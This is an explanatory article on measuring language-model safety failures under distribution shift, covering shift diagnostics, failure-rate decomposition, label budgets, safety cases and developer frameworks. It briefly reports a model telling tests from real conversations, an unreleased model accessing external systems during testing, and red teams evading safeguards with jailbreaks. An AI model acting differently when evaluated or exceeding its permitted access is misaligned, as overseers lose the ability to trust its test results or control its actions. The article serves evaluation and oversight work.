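*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns this pattern into an automatic diagnosis by running two tests together, one on the inputs alone and one on scores that also use the true labels. Each test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the new data differ from the old. If an alarm is set to go off at 100 dollars, it has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so when nothing has changed. When the input test detects a change, the system reweights the old examples, and the labelled test then raises an alarm only if reweighting doesn't account for the change. An alarm from the labelled test alone indicates a concept shift. In the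 paper's example, a model predicts sepsis from a patient's age, and a new microbe makes the disease worse in children while the mix of patients' ages stays the same.

If both tests detect a shift, the new requests may be unlike any old ones, or the traffic and the standard may both have changed. The diagnosis also depends on what the inputs record, since a change in user intent that they don't show would look like a concept shift.

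Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use labelled samples from both periods to test each part of the distribution separately. They measure the difference between the periods with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. It splits in two ways, like the joint distribution itself:

total shift = shift in p(x) + shift in p(y|x) = shift in p(y) + shift in p(x|y)

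Under a pure covariate shift the p(y|x) term is zero, and under a pure label shift the p(x|y) term is zero. To test for a label shift, the method shuffles the tags "old" and "new" among the harmful requests, and separately among the harmless ones. If the real tags give a much larger difference than the shuffled ones, the requests within a group have changed. The test for a covariate shift is less reliable because errors in its estimate of p(y|x) can cause false alarms. If both tests find a change, the shift is neither purely covariate nor purely label.

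A small labelled sample is sometimes enough to tell covariate shift from label shift. In the locked-phone traffic described earlier, 47% of the new requests with the ambiguous wording are harmful under covariate shift and 67% under label shift. A reviewer who labelled 50 of these requests would expect to find about 24 harmful ones under covariate shift and 33 under label shift. A sample of that size would distinguish the two about four times in five.

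### Splitting a changed failure rate

Suppose the service with two languages has new labels as well as old ones. As before, the second language has grown from 10% to 50% of harmful requests. The model still fails on 1% of harmful requests in English, but its failure rate in the second language has risen from 11% to 17%.

| | Share of harmful requests, old | Share, new | Failure rate, old | Failure rate, new |
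|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Second language | 10% | 50% | 11% | 17% |
| Overall | | | 2% | 9% |

The rate has risen by 7 points. Applying the old failure rates to the new mix gives 6%, the same result as reweighting the old tests. The new mix therefore accounts for 4 points, and the remaining 3 come from changes within the languages. In general, if stratum k has share w and failure rate r in the old data, and w′ and r′ in the new data,

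change = Σ (w′ − w) · r + Σ w′ · (r′ − r)

where each sum runs over all the strata.

This split depends on the order of the steps. If the developer changes the failure rates first and the mix second, the new mix accounts for 6.4 points and the changes within languages for 0.6. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa faced the same problem in 1955 when comparing death rates between populations with different age structures. Kitagawa's solution averages the two populations' rates and shares, which here assigns 5.2 points to the mix and 1.8 to the rates. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) relates this solution to later methods in economics. Kitagawa also proposed a version with a third term for the interaction, which gives 4 points to the mix, 0.6 to the rates and 2.4 to both together.

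All of these splits are valid. The first suits a developer who wants to know how much of the rise they could have predicted by reweighting. But the developer should also report that the rate in the second language rose from 11% to 17%, because that increase doesn't depend on the order.

A small sample may not establish even that. With 100 old tests and 200 new ones in the second language, the 6-point rise has a standard error of 4.1 points, so it could be due to chance. Even unlimited new labels would only reduce the standard error to 3.1 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the old tests. If the developer has kept requests and responses from the old period, it can label more of them. With 400 labels from each period, the standard error falls to 2.4 points.

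### Relabelling old items

The model is fixed, so unless the rise within the second language is due to chance, the standard may have changed, or the requests in that language may have changed in a way that language alone doesn't capture. Suppose the model fails on 5% of plain requests in the second language and 65% of role-play requests. If role-play grows from 10% to 20% of harmful requests in that language, the failure rate rises from 11% to 17% with no change in any label.

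Reviewers can separate the two causes by judging the old requests and responses again under the current standard. If 17 of the 100 old responses in the second language now count as unsafe, the new standard explains the whole rise. If the count is still 11, the requests have changed. If it is 14, each cause accounts for half the rise, or 1.5 of the 3 points. The comparison is also more precise because both verdicts concern the same items. If six verdicts change and the count rises from 11 to 17, the standard error of the rise is 2.4 points, compared with 4.9 for two separate samples of 100.

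The old items should include harmless requests, because an assessment made up only of harmful ones can't show how many formerly harmless requests a new rule has banned. In the earlier example, the newly banned questions about poisons made up 0.2% of traffic, so a random sample would need about 1,500 requests to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A developer who knows what the new rule covers can search for such questions instead.

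Statisticians use the same technique for causes of death. *COVID-19 as cause of death* describes "bridge coding", in which they process the same set of death certificates with two methods, such as those used before and after a revision of the International Classification of Diseases.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and sorted them into four levels of risk. After a change in moderation policy, 10,000 of the posts received different labels. Their content was the same, so this measures concept shift directly, although the share of changed labels may be different in the platform's ordinary traffic. To classify a new post, their moderation system finds the 16 most similar stored posts, and those that are similar enough vote with their current labels. Relabelling the stored posts therefore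 updates the system without retraining.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling existing data after a policy revision is often impractical. This is a serious obstacle when a whole training set is needed, but measuring the revision's effect takes only a sample. If the new policy changes one label in five, 400 relabelled items are enough to estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points.

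### A general method without strata

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, extend the decomposition to inputs that don't fall into a few obvious groups. Failure rates on old and new data are comparable only for requests that occur in both, so the method defines a shared mix, which favours requests that are common in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p_old(x) · p_new(x) / (p_old(x) + p_new(x))

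As in importance weighting, a classifier learns to tell old requests from new ones. The method weights each old item by the probability that a request like it is new, and each new item by the probability that a request like it is old. Both weighted samples then have the shared mix, and the change in the failure rate splits into three steps:

1. from the old mix to the shared mix, with the old verdicts
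2. from the old verdicts to the new ones, on the shared mix
3. from the shared mix to the new mix, with the new verdicts

In the two-language example, the shared mix is 79% English, and the failure rate goes from 2% to 3.1%, then 4.3%, then 9%. The change in verdicts now accounts for 1.2 points instead of 3. The failure rate in the second language rises by 6 points whichever method is used, but this method multiplies that rise by the language's 21% share of the shared mix instead of by 50%.

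The last step also includes new kinds of request. A third language that appears only in the new traffic is not in the shared mix, so all its failures count toward the last step. A large last step is therefore a reason to collect tests of unfamiliar requests, while a large first step suggests that reweighting the old tests will help.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts whether people have jobs. They trained it on West Virginia census data that left out education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in p(y|x). The definition of a job was the same in both states, but the inputs lacked a feature that affects employment. Once the researchers added education, a model trained only on West Virginia data reached 70% in Maryland. A developer who finds a large middle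 step should look for a missing feature as well as a changed standard.

Another experiment tested a network that learns to make old and new satellite images look alike. It reduced the loss due to the mix of features but increased the loss due to p(y|x) given those features, and overall the network did no better on new images than an ordinary one. A description that hides differences between old and new requests could likewise turn a change in the mix into an apparent change in verdicts. If the description instead makes the two periods perfectly distinguishable, as Leong's embeddings did, there is no shared mix to compare.

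An average can also hide opposite changes, such as a rise in failures on coding requests and an equal fall on medical ones. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore splits the change into a covariate part and an outcome part, then tests whether either part has caused a large loss in some subgroup. It also looks for small sets of features that explain the loss.

### When labels and a few features change together

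*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes an assumption for handling mixed shifts without new labels. Under "sparse joint shift", the labels and a few features may change together in any way, but the other features must be distributed as before among cases with the same label and values of the changed features. In the paper's example, the share of customers who leave a company rises in some states and falls in others, but the customers who leave in each state resemble those who left before.

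If language is the only feature that changes, this amounts to a separate label shift in each language. Suppose the earlier monitor, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% in both languages, flags 0.19% of English requests and 0.46% of requests in the second language. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives base rates of 0.1% and 0.4%. The changed feature is usually unknown, so Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, searches for a small set of features and a weighting of the old labelled data that together reproduce the new unlabelled data.

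The answer is identifiable if the features that did not change still help to distinguish the labels. More precisely, after fixing both the features that really changed and any rival set of the same size, the old distributions of the remaining features, one for each label, must be linearly independent. With two labels, harmful and harmless requests in the same language and on the same topic must still differ in some other way. If more than half of the features may change, there may be none left to compare.

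*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) shows that the condition fails if the fixed features already contain everything in the input that bears on the label. A summary with this property is what a developer needs under covariate shift, but here it prevents identification, because the rest of the request adds no information about whether the request is harmful.

Chen and colleagues tested SEES on COVID-19 test data. In the original data, 40% of both young and old people tested positive. In the new data, they raised this to 50% for the young and 80% for the old, to imitate a variant that affects older people more. SEES correctly identified age as the changed feature and estimated a 16.7-point change in the classifier's accuracy, close to the true 15.5. The label-shift method from Lipton and colleagues estimated 26.3 points, and a covariate-shift method called KLIEP estimated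 1.6.

That test satisfied the assumption by design. The researchers also used three datasets with natural shifts, two between US states and one between years. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
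| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version had the smallest error each time. The discrete version, which has the stronger mathematical guarantee, was slightly worse than the label-shift method on the insurance data. Both versions were slightly worse than that method under a pure label shift, and their errors tended to grow as more features changed.

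An error of 2 points is as large as the whole failure rate in the invented claim. The assumption also fails if malicious users in one language adopt a new wording, unless the method treats wording as one of the changed features. Like other label-free methods, SEES would miss a change in the standard alone. It is most useful for suggesting which features to examine, and a labelled sample from those groups can then test its result.

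### Watching harm-related regions

Developers can also choose where to look by monitoring the parts of the traffic where harm is likely. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers of toxic comments. It compares new comments with old ones using five families of monitors, which track the general wording, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, its predictions of toxicity and the toxic comments it misses. An alarm from any of them triggers retraining.

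The researchers trained a classifier on earlier comments from the public Civil Comments collection and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. In a second experiment, they trained it on the Jigsaw collection and tested it on DynaHate, which contains hate speech that people wrote to be hard to detect. The table shows how much the main measures changed.

| Measure | Uses human labels or annotations | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
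|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | No | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Share of identity attacks | Yes | 0.005 | 0.033 (alarm) | not available |
| Mean identity-attack score | Yes | 0.01 | 0.031 (alarm) | not available |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.219 (alarm) |
| Mean predicted toxicity | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | 0.141 (alarm) |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Yes | 0.005 | 0.012 (alarm) | 0.131 (alarm) |

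Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring general wording alone can miss changes that matter for safety. But on Civil Comments, only measures that used human labels or annotations raised an alarm. The experiment therefore supports labelling at least as much as it supports watching harmful regions. For live use, where immediate labels may not exist, Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but they did not test these.

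The measure of missed comments also mixes two kinds of shift, because it equals the share of comments that are toxic times the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. It rose by 13 points on DynaHate, where the published figures imply that about 55% of comments were toxic. If the classifier caught about 85% of toxic comments in the Jigsaw data, the level the researchers tuned it to, then about 19% of the Jigsaw comments were toxic. On that assumption, the larger share of toxic comments accounts for about 5 of the 13 points, and the classifier's higher miss rate accounts for the other 8.

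After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 examples, mostly ones the classifier is likely to get wrong. This raised the share of toxic comments it caught from 85% to 88% on Civil Comments and from 71% to 85% on DynaHate. The comparison with retraining on 800 random examples is less trustworthy. With random examples, the classifier reportedly caught a smaller share of toxic comments, but the toxic comments it missed also made up a smaller share of all comments. Both results can't be right if the two methods were tested on the same comments.

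### How many labels a claim needs

Diagnosing a large change within a known group may take a few hundred labels. Supporting a claim about rare failures across all traffic takes far more. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n samples without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. To support a claim of at most 30 unsafe responses per million, a developer therefore needs about

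3 / 0.00003 = 100,000 labels

with no failures among them. At one minute per response, that is nearly 1,700 hours of work.

Even a sample of 100,000 may be too small. If the true rate were 10 per million, well within the claim, a sample of that size would contain no failures only 37% of the time. One failure would raise the upper bound to 47 per million, and three would raise it to 78. If reviewers miss a tenth of unsafe responses, the required sample grows to about 111,000. Many requests from the same user also provide less information than the same number from different users, because their failures tend to occur together.

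Kaur points out that a sample of 100,000 with no failures only halves the odds that the true failure rate is 14 per million rather than 7. For rarer failures, a clean sample of that size would not even halve the odds, so Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed when a developer knows which requests to suspect. If a slice makes up a share a of the traffic, n clean labels from it show that it contributes at most about 3a/n to the overall failure rate. The invented monitor flags 0.19% of traffic, so 190 clean labels would show that flagged requests contribute at most about 30 unsafe responses per million requests overall.

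In the release-day traffic, some of those labels would probably be "unsafe". If the model fails equally often on flagged and unflagged harmful requests, about 18 of the 30 unsafe responses per million are in the flagged slice. A sample of 1,000 flagged requests would include nine or ten that received unsafe responses, giving an estimate of 18 per million with a standard error of about 6.

The other 12 are among the 998,000 unflagged requests, so sampling from the flagged slice cannot find them. If 1,000 randomly sampled unflagged responses were all labelled safe, the failure rate among unflagged requests could still be as high as about 3,000 per million, a hundred times the claimed rate. A modest random sample can still catch a very large increase. If one in 1,000 unflagged responses had become unsafe, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe response.

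## Stating the traffic assumptions in a safety argument

The number of labels a developer needs depends on what it has claimed and under which conditions. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power state the claim and its conditions in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the system to be "safe for a given application in a given environment". A language model's traffic is a large part of its environment.

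*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Traffic assumptions belong in the arguments. For example, a developer might have evidence that its model failed on 2% of test requests and claim that the model fails on 2% of harmful requests in use. To connect the evidence to the claim, the developer has to argue that the test requests resemble the traffic and that the graders applied the right rule. This step is easy to leave out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 50% on stating its assumptions, because the developer acknowledged in its framework that safety cases need many assumptions but did not list them.

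### The assumptions in a published example

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a safety case for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that, with safeguards in place, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a threshold T. The developer supports it in three steps:

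1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered along one particular route to harm.
2. A red team tries to get the requests answered despite the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes.
3. The developer adds this time to the time a novice would need anyway, and estimates how likely a novice still is to succeed.

The added risk per year is then

added risk = a · D · ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] · f(t) dt

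Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt. The other two functions give the chance of success after time t, with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant. (The paper prints the wrong function in its formula for the risk without an assistant, but its definitions make the intended one clear.)

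Suppose novices make 200 attempts a year, and the assistant raises their average chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, adding 0.2 successful attempts a year. If T corresponds to 0.3 added successes a year, the claim is true. If the number of attempts doubles, the assistant adds 0.4 and the claim is false, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

The first step of the argument relies on a fixed mix of requests. Clymer and colleagues want the share of requests at each stage of the route to match what a malicious user would send, and the only evidence they list for this is expert assessment. They also assume that novices will make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected assistant.

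The argument depends much less on the wording of requests. Red-teamers may rephrase, split up or disguise a request however they like. They keep testing after release and can buy jailbreaks on the black market, so the tests can include new disguises that spread among attackers. The tests would still miss a new goal, because it would not be on the experts' list.

Another step in the argument is that the model behaves the same way in the tests as in deployment. The evidence includes a claim, unsupported by any measurement, that the shift to deployment is small. In OpenAI's replay study, GPT-5.2 could tell nearly all conventional tests from real conversations, which is a reason for doubt.

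For dangers with many routes to harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless uses. If users can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. This replaces an assumption about the mix of requests with one about which requests are hardest to guard against. In the two-language example, a developer who knew the second language was the weaker one could test only that language and use its 11% failure rate as an upper limit for any mix of the two.

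The assumption of a fixed base rate enters through a, the number of attempts per year, which Clymer and colleagues hold constant and spread evenly over time. Because a is a count, not a share of traffic, it would double if total traffic doubled at the same base rate. They also simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed T, so a developer who responds within one month is fast enough. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts. A well-publicised jailbreak would probably attract more people, which would leave the developer less time.

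The fixed standard consists of the threshold T, the list of harmful requests and the grading rule, which scores each response from 0 to 1 by how much it helps compared with an unprotected assistant's answer. Because this standard depends on real harm, revising a content policy would not affect it, but changes in the world could. Clymer and colleagues mention that the parts of a route to harm that don't involve AI may become easier, and an answer that used to be harmless might then supply the last missing piece.

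The imaginary developer keeps testing its safeguards after release, so it will notice if they become easier to evade. Clymer and colleagues recommend revisiting the other assumptions too, but the developer's procedures set no date or trigger for estimating *a* again or compiling a new list of requests.

### Claims tied to indicators

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that a fixed safety argument can become obsolete when operating conditions change. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015 to deal with this. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai describe the idea as connecting safety monitoring to changes in the argument. Cârlan and colleagues applied dynamic safety cases to advanced AI models in 2024. Lee, Zhu and colleagues summarise the Cârlan system as linking claims to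 live measurements and partly automating the revision of the safety case.

The links are safety performance indicators, a concept from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators, such as how often a classifier is unsure, give earlier warning.

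Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested such an indicator on software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. The software had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests, or 95.7%. In the simulator, a frame counted as a violation if the software missed at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, the method turned the counts into three numbers that add up to 1:

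belief = good frames / 12, disbelief = violations / 12, uncertainty = 2 / 12

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83, and seven good frames with three violations give 0.58. The method then updates confidence in the original claim, which rises slowly with good frames and drops immediately after a violation.

The indicator could count missed cones only because the simulator records where every cone is. A deployed chatbot has no such record, so an equivalent indicator would need verdicts from reviewers. The table shows how each shift affects five possible indicators for a language model.

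| Indicator | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic that a monitor flags | Rises with the base rate if the monitor recognises the new harmful requests | May rise or fall | No response |
| Share of traffic in each language | Almost no response, because harmful requests are rare | Responds if the mix of languages changes | No response |
| How much requests differ from the tested ones | Almost no response | Responds if the new kinds of request are common enough | No response |
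| Time a red team needs to evade the safeguards | No response | Responds once the red team learns the new method | Responds only if graders apply the new rule |
| Failure rate in a new labelled sample of harmful requests | No response, because the rate is the same | Responds | Responds only if reviewers apply the new rule |

No indicator computed from traffic alone responds to a pure concept shift. After the hypothetical ban on explanations of poisons, an indicator based on the monitor's flags would stay below its threshold. With the method for traffic cones, each period without a violation would then wrongly raise confidence in the old failure rate of 2%, when the true rate under the new rule was 64%.

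As a partial remedy, Herd and colleagues suggest increasing a claim's uncertainty as its evidence ages. They also allow indicators that update after a particular event or on a schedule. A developer could treat a new version of the content policy as such an event, and relabel old responses on a schedule to catch gradual changes. These triggers belong in a dynamic safety case even though they are unrelated to traffic.

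Under covariate shift, it is difficult to know how a change in the traffic mix affects the claim. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant components, observes that run-time monitors usually report only whether a system has violated a constraint and cannot account for how often each context, such as rain or night, occurs. A chatbot's indicator would have the same weakness if it reported a change in the mix of languages without recalculating the failure rate. In the two-language example, the recalculation is a simple weighted average that a safety case could include.

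### Out-of-distribution detection as evidence

Engineers of autonomous vehicles and robots already use detectors of unfamiliar inputs in their safety cases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case works together with such a detector while the system is running. The review by Hodge and colleagues finds uses throughout development:

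- When engineers specify the system, they can set a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given sensitivity.
- Before training, a detector can help show that the data cover the intended operating conditions.
- Before release, its results can be one of the criteria for accepting the software.
- In operation, an alarm can call a human operator, switch the system to a safe fallback, or lead engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

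Hodge and colleagues separate inputs outside the operational design domain from inputs within it that the model handles badly. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The manufacturer can deal with the Chinese sign by forbidding driving in China, but it has to collect more pictures of the rare European sign.

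This distinction also applies to language models with a narrow purpose. A bank's assistant that serves customers in English can decline requests in other languages. A general chatbot is more like a car meant to drive anywhere, whose domain is the whole real world, as Hodge and colleagues point out. No request is outside the chatbot's domain, so a detector can only show that a request is unlike the tested ones.

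Engineers can set numerical limits on conditions such as rain and wind speed, but nobody can list everything people might type into a language model. A developer can still list the conditions it can count: languages, system prompts, available tools, attached files and conversation length. It can enforce limits on some of these, for example by not accepting files until it has tested them. However, the list will not cover new ways of disguising a harmful request.

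Hodge and colleagues warn against treating unfamiliar inputs as unsafe, since a system may handle them well. They also report that detectors perform poorly on inputs that look familiar but differ in meaning. This is a serious weakness for text, where a harmful request can closely resemble a harmless one. Fallbacks also make a system less useful when the detector is wrong. If a chatbot declined every request that its detector flagged as unfamiliar, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 needless refusals per million requests.

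In a safety case for a chatbot, a detector can support only the claim that most requests resemble tested requests in the ways the detector measures.

### What makes developers reassess a deployed model

Published safety frameworks contain some triggers that could apply to a model whose weights have not changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is undated, but ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, recorded a version on July 21, 2026. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, the framework commits OpenAI to reassess the risks and update its report if the basis for accepting them has been "materially undermined". Its examples include a serious incident and a case where "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk".

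A change in use could include a change in traffic, but the framework does not state how large a change in traffic would have to be. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, so an unchanged model could pass this check even if its traffic had changed.

Traffic assumptions fit naturally into the framework. OpenAI documents why it accepts a model's risks, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A rise in the base rate or a new language in the traffic could be one of these conditions.

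OpenAI's triggers for reassessing safeguards may soon change. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described "an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards" under a separate framework for severe risks. On August 19, 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of that framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during testing.

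Anthropic reviews its deployed models mainly on a schedule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) commits Anthropic to "a Risk Report every 3-6 months" that covers all publicly deployed models, so an old model gets a new review even if nobody has noticed a problem. Anthropic also publishes analyses between these reports when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. A change in an existing model's traffic is not one of these triggers.

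The schedule protects better against changes that are not visible in the traffic, provided the reviewers look for them. But both frameworks concern extreme harm. OpenAI's covers events such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic's covers catastrophic risks. If an ordinary failure rate reported in a system card rose from 2% to 6%, neither framework would require the developer to measure it again.

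### One vague claim, rewritten as three

Suppose the developer of the invented service claims that its assistant "reliably refuses harmful requests". No observation could clearly contradict this. Three more specific claims could replace it:

1. **Conditional rate.** With the standard system prompt, the model gives unsafe responses to at most 2% of harmful requests in English and at most 18% in the second language. The claim does not cover other languages or conversations with attached files.
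2. **Total rate.** The service gives at most 100 unsafe responses per million requests, as long as at most 0.2% of requests are harmful and at most a tenth of those are in the second language.
3. **Standard.** Both rates use the content policy of September 1, 2026. Current reviewers who apply that policy would confirm at least 99% of the recorded verdicts.

The first claim follows from the original assessment. The model failed 9 of 900 tests in English and 11 of 100 in the second language, which gives 95% upper bounds on the failure rate of about 1.7% and 17.6%. The second bound is loose because there were few tests. A new labelled sample in either language could show that the claim is false, and a count of languages in the traffic would show how many requests the claim does not cover.

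The second claim combines these limits with one for harmless requests. At a base rate of 0.2%, a million requests include 1,800 harmful ones in English and 200 in the second language. At the maximum failure rates, the model gives 36 unsafe responses to each group. If it fails on at most 0.002% of harmless requests, that adds at most 20 more, for a total of at most 92.

The developer can use the monitor's flag rate to check whether the base rate is approaching its ceiling. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor would flag 0.28% of traffic at the ceiling, so the developer could start a review when the flag rate reaches 0.25%. If the base rate turned out to be 0.5%, the second claim would no longer apply, but the first could still be true. The developer would also need to label some unflagged requests, because the monitor may miss a new kind of misuse.

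The developer can test the third claim separately by having reviewers judge 300 old responses again without seeing the earlier verdicts. If they changed none, the developer could be 95% confident that they would confirm at least 99% of the earlier verdicts. Changing even 1% of the verdicts on harmful requests from safe to unsafe would raise a failure rate of 2% to 3%.

### Whether the detail is worth its cost

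A developer could object that such claims take a lot of work to produce and soon go out of date. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that indicator thresholds may need extensive tuning. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. The mix of languages may change within months, and a published breakdown shows attackers which language to try.

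A vague safety claim goes out of date as quickly as a detailed one, but nobody can tell when. Much of the detail takes almost no work to add, because the developer already knows which languages it tested and which policy its graders used. Stating each condition separately also makes the argument easier to update. If the policy changed to ban explanations of poisons, the developer would have to relabel old tests on that subject and add new ones, but could keep its other verdicts.

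The concern about attackers is a reason to limit who sees the breakdown. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows the company to remove details from the public version of a Risk Report for public safety, while at least 200 employees receive the full version. In some cases, outside reviewers also see a version with few or no redactions.

The objection is strongest against the total rate. To support the limit of 0.002% for harmless requests, the developer would need at least 150,000 labelled responses with no failures. A small developer that cannot afford this would do better to publish the conditional rates and the date of its policy, and make no claim about the total rate.
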